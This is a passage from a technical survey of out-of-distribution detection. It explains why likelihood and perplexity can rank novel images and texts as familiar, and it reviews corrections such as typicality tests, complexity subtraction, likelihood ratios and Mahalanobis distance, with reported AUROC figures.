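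Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, used this decomposition to explain the image results. They also asked when a failure on average becomes a failure on most individual inputs. Let μ be the average negative log-likelihood of familiar inputs minus that of novel inputs, and σ² the sum of the two variances. By Chebyshev's inequality, if μ is positive, a random novel input has a higher likelihood than a random familiar one with probability at least 1 − σ²/μ². For 100 flips of the familiar 0.9 coin against 100 of the novel two-headed coin, μ is 31.7 bits and σ² is 90.4, so the bound is 0.91. The exact probability is 0.99997, because the two-headed coin's sequence has the higher likelihood unless the 0.9 coin also lands heads on all 100 flips.

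Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem did not measure entropy, which is hard to do in thousands of dimensions. They judged from appearance that photographs of animals and vehicles are more complex than house numbers. Single-color images are also consistent with the entropy explanation, because they are as simple as an image can be. In Nalisnick and colleagues' experiments, these images took 0.589 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model, far less than even the house numbers.

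Kim and Yoon tested this more directly by adding random noise to the house numbers, which raises their entropy. The AUROC rose steadily with the strength of the noise and was close to 1 once the noise's standard deviation passed about 0.01. But noisy house numbers are also less like clean photographs, so the noise may have raised the KL term too. Their proof doesn't show how much each term contributed, because it assumes only that the KL term isn't negative.

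### The typical set

The CIFAR-10 model gives house numbers a high likelihood, but nobody saw it generate one. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time shows how both can be true. A particular run of 100 flips with ten tails is about 3.5 billion times less probable than 100 heads. But there are about 17 trillion such runs, and their combined probability is 13%, while 100 heads can happen in only one way.

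The typical set contains the outcomes whose cost per symbol is close to the entropy. For a sequence x of n symbols, the condition is

|(1/n) log₂(1/p(x)) − H(p)| ≤ ε,

where ε is a small tolerance. As sequences get longer, nearly all the probability falls inside this set. An unbroken run of heads costs 0.152 bits per flip instead of 0.469, so it lies outside the set for any tolerance below 0.317, even though it is the most probable run of all.

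*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) suggests that images of house numbers can have high density under a model that would almost never generate them. Its example is a bell curve over images, centred on a uniformly grey picture. The grey picture has the highest density, but in 3,072 dimensions almost every sample lies about √3072 ≈ 55 standard deviations from the centre, because there is so much more space at that distance, and none of the samples looks grey. Similarly, an all-black image had the highest density of all the inputs the researchers tried on the FashionMNIST model, but the model never generated one. On this view, a detector should flag inputs with unusually high likelihood as well as those with unusually low likelihood.

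Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, object that the typical set is an arbitrary test for novelty. Their example is a long run of trials that each succeed with probability 0.75. The typical set contains runs with about 75% successes and leaves out the unbroken run of successes. Replacing one typical run, such as the one whose failures all come at the end, with the unbroken run gives a set of the same size that is slightly more probable. With 100 trials, the unbroken run is about 850 billion times as probable as the run it replaces. If falling outside a small, highly probable set made an outcome novel, the typical run that was removed would now count as novel.

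A run of 100 heads is still suspicious because another source explains it better. If one coin in 1,000 has two heads and the rest land heads 90% of the time, such a run has a 97% probability of coming from a two-headed coin. Calculating this requires a guess about the alternative source, which is the missing numerator that Li and colleagues point to.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath also prove that, without such a guess, every test fails to detect some kind of novelty. For example, points drawn from a circular two-dimensional bell curve can each be moved onto a diagonal line without changing their distance from the centre. The points then lie on a line instead of filling the plane, but their densities under the original curve are the same, so Bishop's rule and the typicality test both get an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

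### Variance and curvature

For images, Nalisnick and colleagues have a more specific account, based on how much the pixels vary. They approximate the logarithm of the model's density by a quadratic curve around the average image. If the familiar and novel data have the same average, the gap between their mean log-likelihoods is

E_novel[log p(x)] − E_familiar[log p(x)] ≈ ½ Tr[C (Σ_novel − Σ_familiar)],

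where C is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes the curvature of the log-density, and each Σ is a covariance matrix, which describes how the data vary. Around a single peak, the log-density curves downwards, so C is negative. When novel data vary less than familiar data, the difference in brackets is negative too, and the product is positive. The novel data sit closer to the peak.

Suppose familiar inputs are single numbers from a bell curve centred on 0 with variance 1, and novel inputs come from a narrower curve with the same centre and variance 0.25. Under the familiar curve, the mean log-density of the novel numbers is higher than that of the familiar ones by ½ × (1 − 0.25) = 0.375, and using low density to detect novelty gives an AUROC of 0.295. If each input has hundreds of independent values like this, the AUROC falls almost to zero.

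The CIFAR-10 photographs and the SVHN house numbers have similar average images, but the house numbers vary less. The variances in the three colour channels, summed over all pixel positions, are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. Shrinking the variance by moving every pixel towards middle grey raised the likelihood of both datasets.

The researchers also had to rule out one part of the model as the cause. A flow computes an image's density by multiplying the density of the random-looking numbers by a correction for how much the network stretches or squeezes the space around the image. In the original Glow, the correction produced the high scores for house numbers. They built a version in which the correction is the same for every image, and the house numbers still scored higher. For this version, the formula predicts the result whatever the model's weights,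 as long as the density of the random-looking numbers has a single peak of the usual kind. The formula is a crude approximation, as the researchers say, and it holds only near the average image.

It also treats each dataset as one cloud, although a set of clothing pictures contains separate clusters of shoes, shirts and bags. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, argue that flows go wrong partly because they have to stretch a single bell curve over several clusters, which leaves high density in the gaps. In a two-dimensional experiment, they trained a flow on two clusters and tested it on points between them. With one bell curve as the base distribution, the average log-likelihood was −3.25 for familiar points and only slightly lower, −4.87, for novel ones. With two bell curves, the average for the novel points fell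 to −40.11.

They also trained Glow on images of trousers and sneakers. Using two bell curves instead of one raised the negative log-likelihood of handwritten digits from 1,372 to 2,680, making the digits look much less familiar. But a single-curve model trained only on trousers still gave the digits a value of only 1,792. Trousers form a single cluster in this scheme, so gaps between clusters cannot fully explain why the digits looked familiar.

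### Density depends on the units

Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, question whether density can define novelty at all. Density is probability per unit of something, and its value depends on the unit. If z = f(x) describes the same object in another way, then for a single variable

p(z) = p(x) / |f′(x)|.

The density falls where f spreads points apart and rises where it pushes them together. For example, in a collection of cubes with sides s of up to one metre, the side length might have density 2s, so that larger cubes are more common. The table shows the density of two cubes from this collection when they are described by side length, face area and volume.

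| Description | Density formula | Cube with 0.1 m side | Cube with 0.9 m side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side length | 2s | 0.20 | 1.80 |
| Area of a face | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Volume | 2/(3s) | 6.67 | 0.74 |

The small cube looks novel by side length, the large one by volume, and neither by area, although the collection is the same in all three rows.

Le Lan and Dinh think that whether an input counts as novel should not change when it is converted to another representation by a reversible mapping. They show that, under weak conditions, there is always a representation in which the density is the same everywhere, so neither Bishop's rule nor the typicality test can tell any two inputs apart. Other representations can give each point any chosen density, even when only one of the input's dimensions changes. Image models work on pixel values, and that choice of representation determines part of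 the ranking.

The argument assumes that familiar data have some density everywhere, and Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath reply that a point the familiar source can never produce has zero density in every description. The argument also applies only to continuous inputs. A text is a sequence of discrete tokens, so it has a probability rather than a density, and renaming the tokens does not change that probability. But a language model's hidden states are continuous, so the argument does apply to a detector that estimates their density. The ratio p(x | novel)/p(x) does not depend on the description, as Li and colleagues point out, because a change of description rescales both densities by the same factor.

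### Errors in the model

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath attribute the problem to the models instead. They argue that no one would expect the true distribution of CIFAR-10 images to produce a house number, so a perfect model would give house numbers zero density. KL(q‖p) would then be infinite, and low entropy could not offset it. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept this argument and conclude that poor model fit may be part of the problem.

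A tiny error in a model's probabilities can make novel items rank as more familiar than familiar ones. Suppose there are a million familiar items, all equally likely, and 10,000 novel items that the familiar source never produces. A model takes 1% of the probability away from the familiar items and spreads it evenly over the novel ones. Each familiar item now has a probability of 0.99 in a million, and each novel item has one in a million. Every novel item therefore ranks as more familiar than every familiar one, and the AUROC is 0. Yet the average negative log-likelihood of the familiar items rises only from 13.8155 to 13.8256. With only 100 novel items, moving 0.01% of the probability has the same effect on the ranking, and the average rises only to 13.8156. This second model would generate a novel item about once in 10,000 samples.

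This could happen with images, because far fewer combinations of pixels make a smooth picture than a textured one. If a model mistakenly gives smooth pictures a small share of its total probability, each one can rank above the textured pictures. Training does little to prevent this error, because maximum likelihood heavily penalizes a model for giving too little probability to a training example but barely penalizes it for giving a little to other inputs.

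Two results support the idea that better models exist but ordinary training doesn't find them. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath trained a version of PixelCNN to lower its density on novel images, and its likelihood on familiar images stayed high. They also cite a finding that replacing Glow's convolutional layers, which focus on small patches of an image, with fully connected ones improved detection but worsened the likelihood. This fits the view that likelihood mostly reflects low-level patterns that many kinds of image share.

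But a better fit to the familiar data does not reliably improve detection. Li and colleagues trained flows of different sizes on celebrity faces and found no strong link between a flow's likelihood on faces and its ability to detect CIFAR-10 images. They also made a density model of an image classifier's features progressively worse, and detection improved at every step. So an operator can't choose a detector by how well it fits the familiar data. The estimation-error view could still be right, because the errors that matter could be too small to affect likelihood on familiar data.

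The claim that CIFAR-10 and SVHN have no images in common can't be tested, as Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath acknowledge. The dispute over why likelihood can rank novel inputs as familiar is still open, and *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) reports the typical set, estimation error and low-level features as competing explanations. The choice among them matters less for language models. Softmax gives every token some probability, so a model can't rule out any text entirely, and its ranking always depends on how the probabilities compare.

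### Repetitive text

Repetitive text is the textual counterpart of a plain grey image. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora and colleagues also tested their two detectors on sentence pairs that other researchers had built to expose weaknesses in language models. They again used GPT-2 for perplexity and RoBERTa for confidence, with ordinary MNLI pairs as the reference data.

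| Test set | What is unusual about the pairs | Perplexity AUROC | Confidence AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | Second sentence swaps in a word of opposite meaning | 0.045 | 0.553 |
| Length mismatch | "and true is true" added five times to the first sentence | 0.196 | 0.516 |
| Numerical reasoning | Reasoning about numbers, with much shared wording | 0.275 | 0.758 |
| Word overlap | "and true is true" added once to the second sentence | 0.424 | 0.617 |
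| Spelling errors | A misspelled word in the first sentence | 0.439 | 0.577 |
| Negation | "and false is not true" added to the second sentence | 0.445 | 0.605 |
| HANS | Template sentences that share most of their words | 0.983 | 0.550 |

The first three sets are highly repetitive, so perplexity ranks them backward. Once a model has read "and true is true" twice, the next copy is easy to predict. Suppose a 20-token sentence averages 5 bits of surprisal per token and is followed by five copies of the 4-token phrase. If the first copy averages 8 bits per token and the other four average half a bit, the total is 100 + 32 + 8 = 140 bits over 40 tokens, or 3.5 bits per token. Adding the strange phrase cuts the perplexity from 32 to about 11. In the antonym pairs, the second sentence largely copies the first, so most of it is easy to predict too.

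Using the total probability of the text instead of the average would not help. Arora and colleagues found that total probability depends heavily on length, since every extra token makes a text less probable.

Features other than repetition also affect perplexity. The HANS pairs share most of their words too, yet perplexity detected them almost perfectly. Arora and colleagues attribute this to the particular templates and syntax of HANS, which may raise perplexity more than the shared words lower it. Perplexity failed on other sets because it had no information about what kind of difference to look for. The differences were easy to find with that information, since a simple word-counting classifier trained on examples of both kinds of pair scored at least 0.973 on every set in the table. Someone who knows the detector can exploit this weakness, and Arora and colleagues warn that an attacker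 could use repetition to get past it.

### One wrong token in a long text

Averaging also causes a problem related to length. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, study a model that has to copy a string of zeros and ones. Their theorem covers transformers that read from left to right and use any common position encoding. It assumes that the model always writes the more probable bit and never gives a bit a probability below some fixed minimum.

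Suppose such a model can copy every opening stretch of an endless string, giving each correct bit a probability of at least 1 − γ. Then for any small ε, and for every length N beyond some point, there is a string of N bits that the model copies wrongly and whose log-perplexity is below

−log(1 − γ) + ε.

If the model is certain of the first string (γ = 0), the log-perplexity of the wrongly copied strings approaches zero as they get longer. This is the perplexity of the correct copy, given the model's own output so far.

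The proof flips one bit of the string that the model copies correctly. One bit is a tiny share of a long string, and earlier work had shown that these transformers give nearly the same output for inputs that differ by a small enough share. The model therefore writes the original string and gets the flipped bit wrong. The loss from that mistake has an upper limit and is averaged over N bits.

Suppose the model gives the correct bit a probability of 0.999 everywhere except at the flipped position, where it gives 0.01. The perplexity of a 10-bit string is then 1.59, well above the 1.001 for a correct copy, but that of a 1,000-bit string is only 1.006.

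Veličković and colleagues tried this on Gemma 3 4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model from Google. They asked it to copy a row of zeros, and then a row of zeros ending in a 1. As the rows got longer, the probability of copying the second row correctly collapsed, while the perplexities of the two rows drew closer together. The curves were noisy because Gemma sometimes predicted a line break or the end of its turn too early. The theorem also shows only that such strings exist, not how often users send similar ones.

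Another experiment tested a small transformer on strings longer than those it was trained on. The researchers trained it to say whether a string of up to 16 bits contains an odd number of ones, and saved a copy every 100 training steps. On new strings of familiar length, copies with lower perplexity were more accurate, with a correlation of −0.94 between log-perplexity and accuracy (measured as an F1 score). On 128-bit strings, the correlation was positive, so copies with lower perplexity tended to be less accurate. The copy that did best on the long strings had one of the worst perplexities because it made its few mistakes with high confidence, which perplexity penalizes heavily.

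Veličković and colleagues also cite measurements on long documents. Gelberg and colleagues (2025) found that a model's perplexity can stay low even when it cannot access the information it needs. Fang and colleagues (2025) argue that an average over thousands of tokens hides the few that matter. An unfamiliarity score that averages over an input has the same weakness. If every token in a 5,000-token contract has a surprisal of 2 bits, except for one strange clause of 20 tokens with 12 bits each, the average is 2.04 bits. The perplexity rises only from 4.0 to 4.1, even though the user may be asking about that clause.

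## Correcting likelihood scores

After the house-number result, researchers looked for ways to correct the ranking while still using likelihood. The simplest correction computes likelihood the same way but changes which values count as suspicious.

### Flagging likelihoods that are too high

The typicality test of Nalisnick and colleagues is a two-sided check of whether inputs fall in the typical set. It takes a batch of M inputs and computes

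score = |(1/M) Σₘ −log p(xₘ) − H|,

where H is the model's entropy. Nobody can calculate the entropy of a large network exactly, so the researchers use the average negative log-likelihood of the training data instead. To set a threshold, they hold back some familiar data from training, draw many random batches of size M from it, score each batch, and take the value that 99% of the scores stay below.

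Suppose each input is a run of 100 flips of the coin that lands heads 90% of the time. The coin's runs have an average negative log-likelihood of 46.9 bits, and the all-heads run has one of 15.2 bits, so its score is the difference, 31.7. Only about 0.2% of the coin's runs score at least that high, so the test flags the all-heads run, which Bishop's rule ranks as the most familiar. But the test ignores the order of the flips. A run of 90 heads followed by ten tails has a negative log-likelihood of 46.9 bits, like every other run with ten tails, so it gets the lowest possible score, 0.

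The test works much better on batches than on single inputs, because averaging narrows the spread of scores. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images and every batch of ten, while flagging about 1% of familiar batches. For example, if familiar inputs take 100 bits to encode on average and novel ones take 90, both with a standard deviation of 10, the scores of single inputs overlap heavily. Averages over 25 inputs have a standard deviation of only 2, so the 10-bit gap is five standard deviations wide.

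Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020), in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, put this as a bound. If p is the familiar source and q the model, the chance that a batch of s familiar inputs falls outside the typical set is at most

(KL(p‖q)² + Var[log q(x)]/s) / ε²,

where ε is the set's tolerance. Ordinary training reduces the first term, and a larger batch reduces the second. With a batch of one, an operator has to widen the tolerance to avoid false alarms, and more novel inputs then fit inside it. This is awkward for a language model, which usually gets its questions one at a time from different people. Batching them helps only if the whole batch is familiar or the whole batch is novel.

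The test can miss unfamiliar images even in large batches. It flagged only about 20% of batches of 150 images from CIFAR-100, whose photographs closely resemble those of CIFAR-10. When Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on celebrity faces, the CIFAR photographs got nearly the same likelihoods as the faces, so averaging over a batch could not separate the two.

In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) doubt that typicality has a sound basis for single inputs. The theorems showing that nearly all samples have about the same log-likelihood apply to independent values and a few other special cases, but not to photographs. In principle, a model could first convert each image into independent random numbers, but this may require a far more accurate model than generating convincing pictures does.

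Even after a perfect conversion, the test could miss an unfamiliar input, because it would check only whether the squares of the numbers average about 1. Wang and colleagues construct a sequence whose first two numbers are a random point on a circle of radius √2, and whose later pairs all repeat the first. The squares average exactly 1, so the sequence passes the test even though it only repeats one pair.

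Their alternative predicts each pixel value from the earlier ones and checks whether the prediction errors are correlated. With a PixelCNN++ model trained on CIFAR-10, this test detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.69 for a two-sided likelihood test. A simple bell-curve model of the pixels scored higher, at 0.95, which suggests that the standard image tests mostly measure sensitivity to texture. On the CIFAR-100 classes that have no counterpart in CIFAR-10, PixelCNN++ scored 0.57 with the two-sided test and 0.58 with the correlation test.

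### Subtracting the length of a compressed copy

If simple images get high likelihoods, one can measure simplicity separately and subtract it. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, compress each image with an ordinary lossless program such as PNG. Their unfamiliarity score is

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x),

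where L(x) is the compressed size and both terms are in bits per dimension. The method needs no training beyond that of the original model.

Suppose a model trained on photographs needs 3.5 bits per dimension to encode a typical photograph and 2.4 to encode a house number, while PNG needs 4.5 and 2.6. Subtracting PNG's figure from the model's gives −1.0 for the photograph and −0.2 for the house number, so the house number now ranks as less familiar. The model saves one bit per dimension over PNG on photographs because it has learned what they look like, but it saves little on house numbers.

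Any compressor implies a probability for each input, equal to 2 to the power of minus its compressed length in bits. The score is the logarithm of the ratio between the compressor's probability and the model's, with the compressor standing in for the unknown source of novel inputs. This assumes that complexity is what distorts the likelihood. Serrà and colleagues support the assumption with a correlation below −0.9 between likelihood and compressed size for models trained on CIFAR-10. They also averaged images of random noise over larger and larger blocks of pixels, and the likelihood rose as the images became simpler.

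With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the correction raised the AUROC on house numbers from 0.083 to 0.950. On CIFAR-100, it raised the AUROC from 0.582 to 0.736 with Glow, but only from 0.526 to 0.535 with PixelCNN++. On TinyImageNet, another set of varied photographs, it lowered the AUROC with PixelCNN++ from 0.642 to 0.589. Wang and colleagues tested a model that predicts pixels one at a time on synthetic images whose novel class was slightly more complex than the familiar one, and found that the correction failed completely.

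Serrà and colleagues expect compressors to work for text too. A general-purpose compressor would shorten the repeated "and true is true", so it might help with repetitive sentence pairs. A one-line question would contain little for it to compress.

### Several statistics at once

Morningstar and colleagues keep typicality's idea of asking how common a value is, but apply it to several statistics of the model. Physicists use the term "density of states" for the number of configurations of a system that share a given value, such as an energy. The unfamiliarity score is

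score(x) = −Σ_d log q_d(T_d(x)),

where T_d is one statistic and q_d is a smoothed histogram of its values on the training data.

The builder trains a generative model on familiar data, holding some back, and computes the statistics for every training example. The builder then makes histograms of these statistics and uses them to compute the scores. If the held-out examples score much like the training examples, the model has not simply memorised its data. Finally, the builder sets the threshold by choosing how many held-out examples to reject.

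Morningstar and colleagues used three statistics for Glow: the likelihood, the density of the random-looking numbers, and the correction for stretching. The likelihood combines the other two, which can hide a difference between images. Suppose a face gets 60 bits from the random-looking numbers and 40 from the correction, while a photograph of a truck gets 40 from the numbers and 60 from the correction. Both images total 100 bits, but the truck is unusual on each part. The table gives the AUROC they measured with Glow on single images.

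| Reference data | Novel inputs | Likelihood | Typicality | Density of states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.064 | 0.870 | 0.973 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.914 | 0.848 | 0.976 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.520 | 0.548 | 0.569 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.404 | 0.634 | 0.861 |

On CelebA faces, typicality did worse than plain likelihood. The faces already had low likelihoods, and the two-sided test also gave high scores to familiar images with high likelihoods.

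The method works only if novel inputs have an unusual value on at least one of the chosen statistics, and on CIFAR-100 they mostly did not. Adding the logarithms also treats the statistics as independent. A variant that draws one boundary around all the statistics reached 0.949 in the last row of the table.

For text, a developer could combine the average surprisal of the whole input with the highest average over any 20 consecutive tokens. A contract with one strange clause would have an ordinary overall average but an unusually high 20-token average.

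### Dividing by a background model

In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) wanted to recognise DNA from bacteria that no one had yet identified. They trained a model on 250-letter fragments from ten classes known before 2011 and tested it on 60 classes discovered after 2016. The model's likelihood detected the new classes with an AUROC of only 0.626. It depended heavily on GC-content, the share of the letters G and C in a fragment. Novel and familiar bacteria can have the same GC-content but differ in their sequence patterns.

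The researchers split an input x into a background part x_B, which follows general statistics of this kind, and a semantic part x_S, which carries the patterns specific to the reference data. If the two are independent, the likelihood is the product p(x_B) p(x_S), as in the derivation by Arora and colleagues. Now take a second model p₀ that has learned only the background statistics. The log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities is

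log [p(x)/p₀(x)] = log [p(x_B)/p₀(x_B)] + log [p(x_S)/p₀(x_S)].

If both models fit the background equally well, the first term is close to log 1 = 0, and only the semantic term remains. This term is useful only if the reference model gives the familiar patterns a much higher probability than the background model does. A low ratio then means an unfamiliar input, so the unfamiliarity score is the negative of the ratio.

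Ren and colleagues trained the background model, the same kind of network, on data in which they had replaced a random 10% to 20% of the letters, enough to break up the longer patterns. Using the likelihood ratio raised the AUROC on DNA from 0.626 to 0.755. On images, with clothing as the reference data and handwritten digits as the novel inputs, it raised the AUROC from 0.089 to 0.994. The background in these images is black pixels, and the share of black pixels in an image had a correlation of 0.85 with its likelihood.

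The method needs a well-chosen corruption rate, and Ren and colleagues tuned theirs on other novel data, such as bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016. Morningstar and colleagues fixed the rate at 15% and used Glow. Their ratio scored 0.064 on house numbers, no better than plain likelihood, although Ren and colleagues had reached 0.930 with PixelCNN++. Morningstar and colleagues suspect that the split into background and content suits models that predict one value at a time, as most language models do.

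The Neyman–Pearson lemma also gives a more general justification for the ratio, since it implies that no other test based on x could do better if p₀ were the true distribution of novel inputs. Zhang and colleagues point out that using likelihood alone is equivalent to using a ratio whose background gives every input the same probability. For text, this amounts to assuming that novel inputs look like random characters.

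### Noisy sentences as a background

Gangal, Arora and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection*, applied the ratio to requests for a digital assistant. For their ROSTD dataset, annotators wrote about 4,600 sensible sentences outside the assistant's known purposes, such as "fix a pot of coffee". They also used SNIPS, where the novel requests came from classes left out of training.

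Both models were small LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text word by word. The researchers trained the background model on sentences in which they had replaced about half the words with random ones, and they tried three ways of picking the replacements.

| Background model | ROSTD AUROC | ROSTD false positive rate at 95% recall | SNIPS AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain likelihood) | 0.954 | 18.9% | 0.817 |
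| All words equally likely | 0.947 | 36.7% | 0.900 |
| Words drawn by frequency | 0.936 | 42.2% | 0.940 |
| Words drawn by square root of frequency | 0.964 | 20.1% | 0.927 |

The paper's own figures contradict its claim that ratios always beat the corresponding plain likelihood. On ROSTD, two of the three backgrounds lowered the AUROC and all three raised the false positive rate. The best scheme on SNIPS was the worst on ROSTD, so a builder needs some novel requests to test the schemes on before picking one.

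A generative classifier gave the best results on ROSTD. It learns a separate likelihood p(x|y) for each class y and adds them up, weighted by how common each class is, so the score can use the labels. Adding the square-root background model raised its AUROC from 0.974 to 0.982 and lowered its false positive rate from 10.9% to 7.4%.

### A fine-tuned model and its base

Anyone who fine-tunes a language model already has a possible background: the base model, meaning the pretrained model before fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues score an input by

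S(x) = log p_base(x) − log p_fine-tuned(x),

which is higher for less familiar inputs. The operator runs the text through both models, adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens and subtracts. Their assumption is that novel inputs will be ordinary human language from outside the reference domain.

Suppose a bank has fine-tuned a model on customer requests, and someone types "Add the garlic to the pan". The base-2 log-probabilities below are invented and treat each word as one token.

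| Token | Base model | Fine-tuned model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add | −9 | −11 | 2 |
| the | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| garlic | −8 | −14 | 6 |
| to | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| the | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| pan | −2 | −6 | 4 |
| Total | −24 | −36 | 12 |

The common words cancel, and "garlic" and "pan" account for 10 of the 12 bits. For a genuine request, "Waive the IBAN surcharge on transfers", the invented totals are −55 under the base model and −40 under the fine-tuned one. Plain likelihood ranks this request as less familiar than the recipe, −40 against −36, because its words are rare. The ratio correctly ranks the request as more familiar, because the request is 2¹⁵ = 32,768 times more probable under the fine-tuned model, while the recipe is 2¹² = 4,096 times more probable under the base model.

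Zhang and colleagues tested the method on near novelty, where the novel inputs differ from the reference data only in their classes, and on far novelty, where they come from a different source. They also treated spam as novel, with ordinary messages as the reference data. These are the AUROCs for Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters.

| Reference data | Novel inputs | Likelihood | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
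| Newsgroup posts | SST-2 film reviews (far) | 0.009 | 1.000 |
| Newsgroup posts | IMDB film reviews (far) | 0.773 | 1.000 |
| ROSTD requests | Requests outside its purposes (near) | 0.965 | 0.994 |
| SNIPS requests | Two left-out classes (near) | 0.942 | 0.995 |
| CLINC150 requests | Out-of-scope requests (near) | 0.820 | 0.915 |
| Enron emails | Spam | 0.719 | 0.992 |
| Text messages | Spam | 0.957 | 0.810 |

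The perfect scores on far novelty need some caution because the newsgroup posts are much longer than the SST-2 reviews. Their total likelihoods are therefore lower, which explains the 0.009, and a ratio of totals does not remove the effect of length. If fine-tuning saves one bit per token, a familiar 400-token post scores −400, while a 20-token review scores near zero whether it is familiar or not. When Saghir matched familiar and novel texts by length, one detector's AUROC on spam fell from 0.919 to 0.530. On CLINC150, catching 95% of the out-of-scope requests with the ratio meant flagging 38.6% of the legitimate ones.

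For question answering, the researchers had the fine-tuned model write an answer first, because short questions contain little text to score. They then computed the ratio for the question alone, the answer alone, the two together, and the answer given the question. The table shows the AUROC for two 7-billion-parameter models. MetaMath was tested with maths problems as the reference data, and a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on law was tested with legal cases. SQuAD and BoolQ contain questions about general text, and PIQA tests physical common sense.

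| Model | Novel questions | Question | Answer | Both | Answer given question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath | SQuAD | 0.214 | 0.638 | 0.653 | 0.739 |
| MetaMath | BoolQ | 0.130 | 0.614 | 0.636 | 0.751 |
| MetaMath | PIQA | 0.968 | 0.921 | 0.987 | 0.988 |
| Law model | SQuAD | 0.246 | 0.908 | 0.205 | 0.392 |
| Law model | BoolQ | 0.387 | 0.888 | 0.269 | 0.131 |
| Law model | PIQA | 0.924 | 0.992 | 0.854 | 0.005 |

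Zhang and colleagues' figures contradict their conclusion that the answer-only ratio consistently beats the others and always scores above 0.5. For MetaMath, the conditional ratio (for the answer given the question) did better on all three sets, and with the 13-billion-parameter version the answer-only ratio scored 0.496 on SQuAD. The answer-only ratio is still the safer choice, because the conditional ratio was almost perfectly backward for the law model on PIQA.

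The question-only ratio is backward in four of the six rows. Short questions alone would not explain this, because an uninformative score would be near 0.5. One possible cause is that developers often fine-tune a model only on the answers in their examples. Such a model may not have become any better at predicting the questions, in which case one of the two models in the ratio is not a proper reference.

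The base model is also a poor background when novel inputs are not ordinary language. The text-message spam contained deliberate misspellings, to which the base model also assigns low probability, so dividing by its probability removed a useful signal. When the researchers fine-tuned a second copy on spam and used that as the background, the AUROC rose from 0.810 to 0.999, but this requires examples of the novel inputs in advance. The size of the base model may also matter. Zhang and colleagues mention an earlier comparison in which a ratio built on GPT-2 performed worse than a method that trains the model to separate groups of inputs.

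The experiments used Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, both from 2023, and the figures may not hold for newer open-weight models. If a newer base model was already trained on a lot of maths or law, fine-tuning on those subjects may change its probabilities less and make the ratio less informative.

*Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (2025) uses a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into data, to compute likelihoods for the internal features of pretrained image networks instead of the raw images. The method needed no labels and performed about as well as the best existing methods, but its results depended on the choice of features and were poor with those from convolutional networks.

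## Measuring distance in a model's hidden states

A simpler way to use a model's internal features is to measure how far the hidden states of a new input are from those of the reference data. This needs no second language model and adds very little computation to running the first one. It requires access to the hidden states, so it suits operators who run an open-weight model themselves better than those who use a commercial model over the internet.

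### From reference data to a score

Ren and colleagues used the method with their BBC summariser, which has an encoder that reads the article and a decoder that writes the summary. For the input, the steps are:

1. Run each reference article through the encoder and keep the final-layer hidden state of every token.
2. Average these vectors to get one vector z per article.
3. Compute the mean μ of the article vectors and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each dimension varies and how the dimensions vary together.
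4. Run a new article through the encoder in the same way and compute the Mahalanobis distance of its vector,

MD(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

This distance is the unfamiliarity score. Suppose the vectors have only two dimensions, with mean (0, 0), variances 4 and 0.25, and no correlation. The formula becomes z₁²/4 + z₂²/0.25, so the point (3, 0) scores 9/4 = 2.25 and the point (0, 1.5) scores 2.25/0.25 = 9. The second point is half as far from the mean in ordinary distance, but it scores higher because the reference data hardly vary in that direction. It is three standard deviations from the mean, while the first point is one and a half.

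The distance is also a likelihood score. A Gaussian in d dimensions with mean μ and covariance Σ gives z the negative log-density

−log p(z) = ½ MD(z) + ½ log|Σ| + (d/2) log 2π,

where |Σ| is the determinant of Σ. The last two terms are the same for every input, so ranking inputs by Mahalanobis distance is the same as ranking them by low density under the Gaussian. In the example, the density at (3, 0) is about 29 times the density at (0, 1.5).

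The distance therefore shares some of likelihood's problems. Like the uniformly grey picture, a vector exactly at the mean ranks as the most familiar input. It scores 0, whereas nearly all the reference vectors score between about 650 and 890 if the data are Gaussian with 768 dimensions. But the distance avoids part of Le Lan and Dinh's objection, because a linear change of description leaves it unchanged. For example, doubling one coordinate quadruples both its squared deviation from the mean and its variance, so the effects cancel. Other changes of description, such as scaling every vector to the same length, can still change how the inputs rank.

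If the reference data have class labels, a builder can compute a mean for each class and one covariance matrix for the variation within classes. The score is the distance to the nearest class mean.

### Which layer, which tokens, which answers

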